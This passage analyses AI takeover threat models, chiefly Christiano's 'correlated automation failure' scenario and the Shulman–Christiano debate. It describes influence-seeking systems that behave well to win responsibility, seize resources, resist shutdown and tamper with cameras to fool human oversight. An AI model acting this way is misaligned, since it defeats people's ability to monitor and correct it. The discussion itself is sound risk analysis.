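A narrow program can make it easier for a later, more general system to take control of resources, even if the narrow program could never do so itself. After years of using one to issue payments, an agency may have dismissed its caseworkers and stopped requiring a person to approve each payment. If the agency replaces the program with a general-purpose agent, the agent inherits the permission to issue payments without approval. A strategic system could then control a million households' income without anyone having decided to give it that control, because the agency originally granted the permission to a much simpler program.

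### Correlated automation failure

In Part II of *What failure looks like*, Christiano describes how a handover could end in a sudden loss of control. Influence-seeking systems behave well at first because being useful earns them more responsibility. Failures along the way might include an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears, or a law enforcement system that starts seizing resources and defending itself when people try to shut it down.

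People could learn from such failures, but Christiano worries that they might fix the small ones so well that no medium-sized one ever alarms them enough to prompt a larger response. In his scenario, society eventually depends on so many automated systems that it couldn't recover from a "correlated automation failure", in which many of them fail together. From then on, influence-seeking systems may gain more by letting such a failure happen and keeping what they can afterwards than by continuing to cooperate.

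He expects the failure to begin during a war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack. A few systems would behave badly under the unusual conditions, making conditions more unusual for other systems and causing more of them to fail. Panicking people would make it worse. The failure could also happen quietly. Military leaders might find that an order they issued is not carried out, and that the systems they would use to respond don't follow their orders either.

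People could endure a few automated systems failing, but many failing at once can stop them from taking control back. Suppose a country has 500 essential automated systems and enough engineers to restore ten a week. The engineers could fix ten failures in a week, but restoring all 500 systems would take 50 weeks, and people can't wait that long for food and water.

Narrow systems could also fail together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that systems sharing a model or data can make the same errors without coordinating. After a group of narrow systems failed, only the damage would stop the survivors from rebuilding. In Christiano's scenario, by contrast, capable influence-seeking systems remain, and people probably can't get rid of them.

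One commenter objected that the systems with the most influence would also have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they should police each other. The world might already be unable to recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, but that doesn't make simultaneous coups likely. Another commenter replied that a system might still prefer a catastrophe if it expected people to take back its influence otherwise. The systems might not need strong coordination either, since many Chinese commanders became warlords in the early twentieth century without it.

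The objection seems right for ordinary times, but it is less reassuring in a crisis, when a system may predict that it will lose its position whatever it does.

### Whether a partial loss of control is stable

In the same comments, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that Christiano's wording would make readers think no robot armies took control in his scenarios. A Vox article had already described the first scenario, in which AI pursues easily measured goals, as one where humans become irrelevant rather than extinct. Shulman thought either scenario would end with AI controlling "the means of coercive force", and that Christiano should say so.

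Christiano answered that people would lose before a robot army could defeat a united humanity, because there are easier ways to lose than a clean war. He worried that stressing this point would make unity look like a solution rather than a stopgap. But he thought stressing the army could also mislead people, since they would be in trouble with or without one. He also didn't see robot armies as an early danger in the first scenario. Developers could probably train AI to take actions whose predicted results look acceptable to people on video, but the videos would still look fine when things had gone badly wrong in ways too complicated for people to see.

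Shulman asked what would stop an AI from tampering with the cameras. Christiano thought weaker AI systems would usually catch early signs of this, though not forever. He expected people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, and was describing what would happen if they didn't. But he agreed that a robot takeover would follow soon after people lost the ability to steer society, perhaps in about a year, because he expected technology to be advancing extremely fast by then. His first scenario therefore describes the last, possibly short, period in which people could still act.

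Shulman then suggested that anything in between is unstable. If AI is fairly well aligned, people will use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage. If people have lost the power to undo it, they will lose nearly all control of the future. He could imagine a world in which AI took over the United States and China but Japan's AI, including its robot army, stayed under human control.

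Davidson makes a similar argument about AI that is only somewhat misaligned. Millions of superintelligent systems would spend years working on alignment at more than 100 times human speed, so they would probably either solve the problem or turn out to be sabotaging the work.

Both arguments rely on AI that can do advanced research, and Shulman's also relies on AI that can run an army, but a benefits program can do neither. A country that had handed many decisions to such programs could stay that way for decades, with its people able to take the decisions back but never quite willing to, until somebody replaced the programs with more capable ones.
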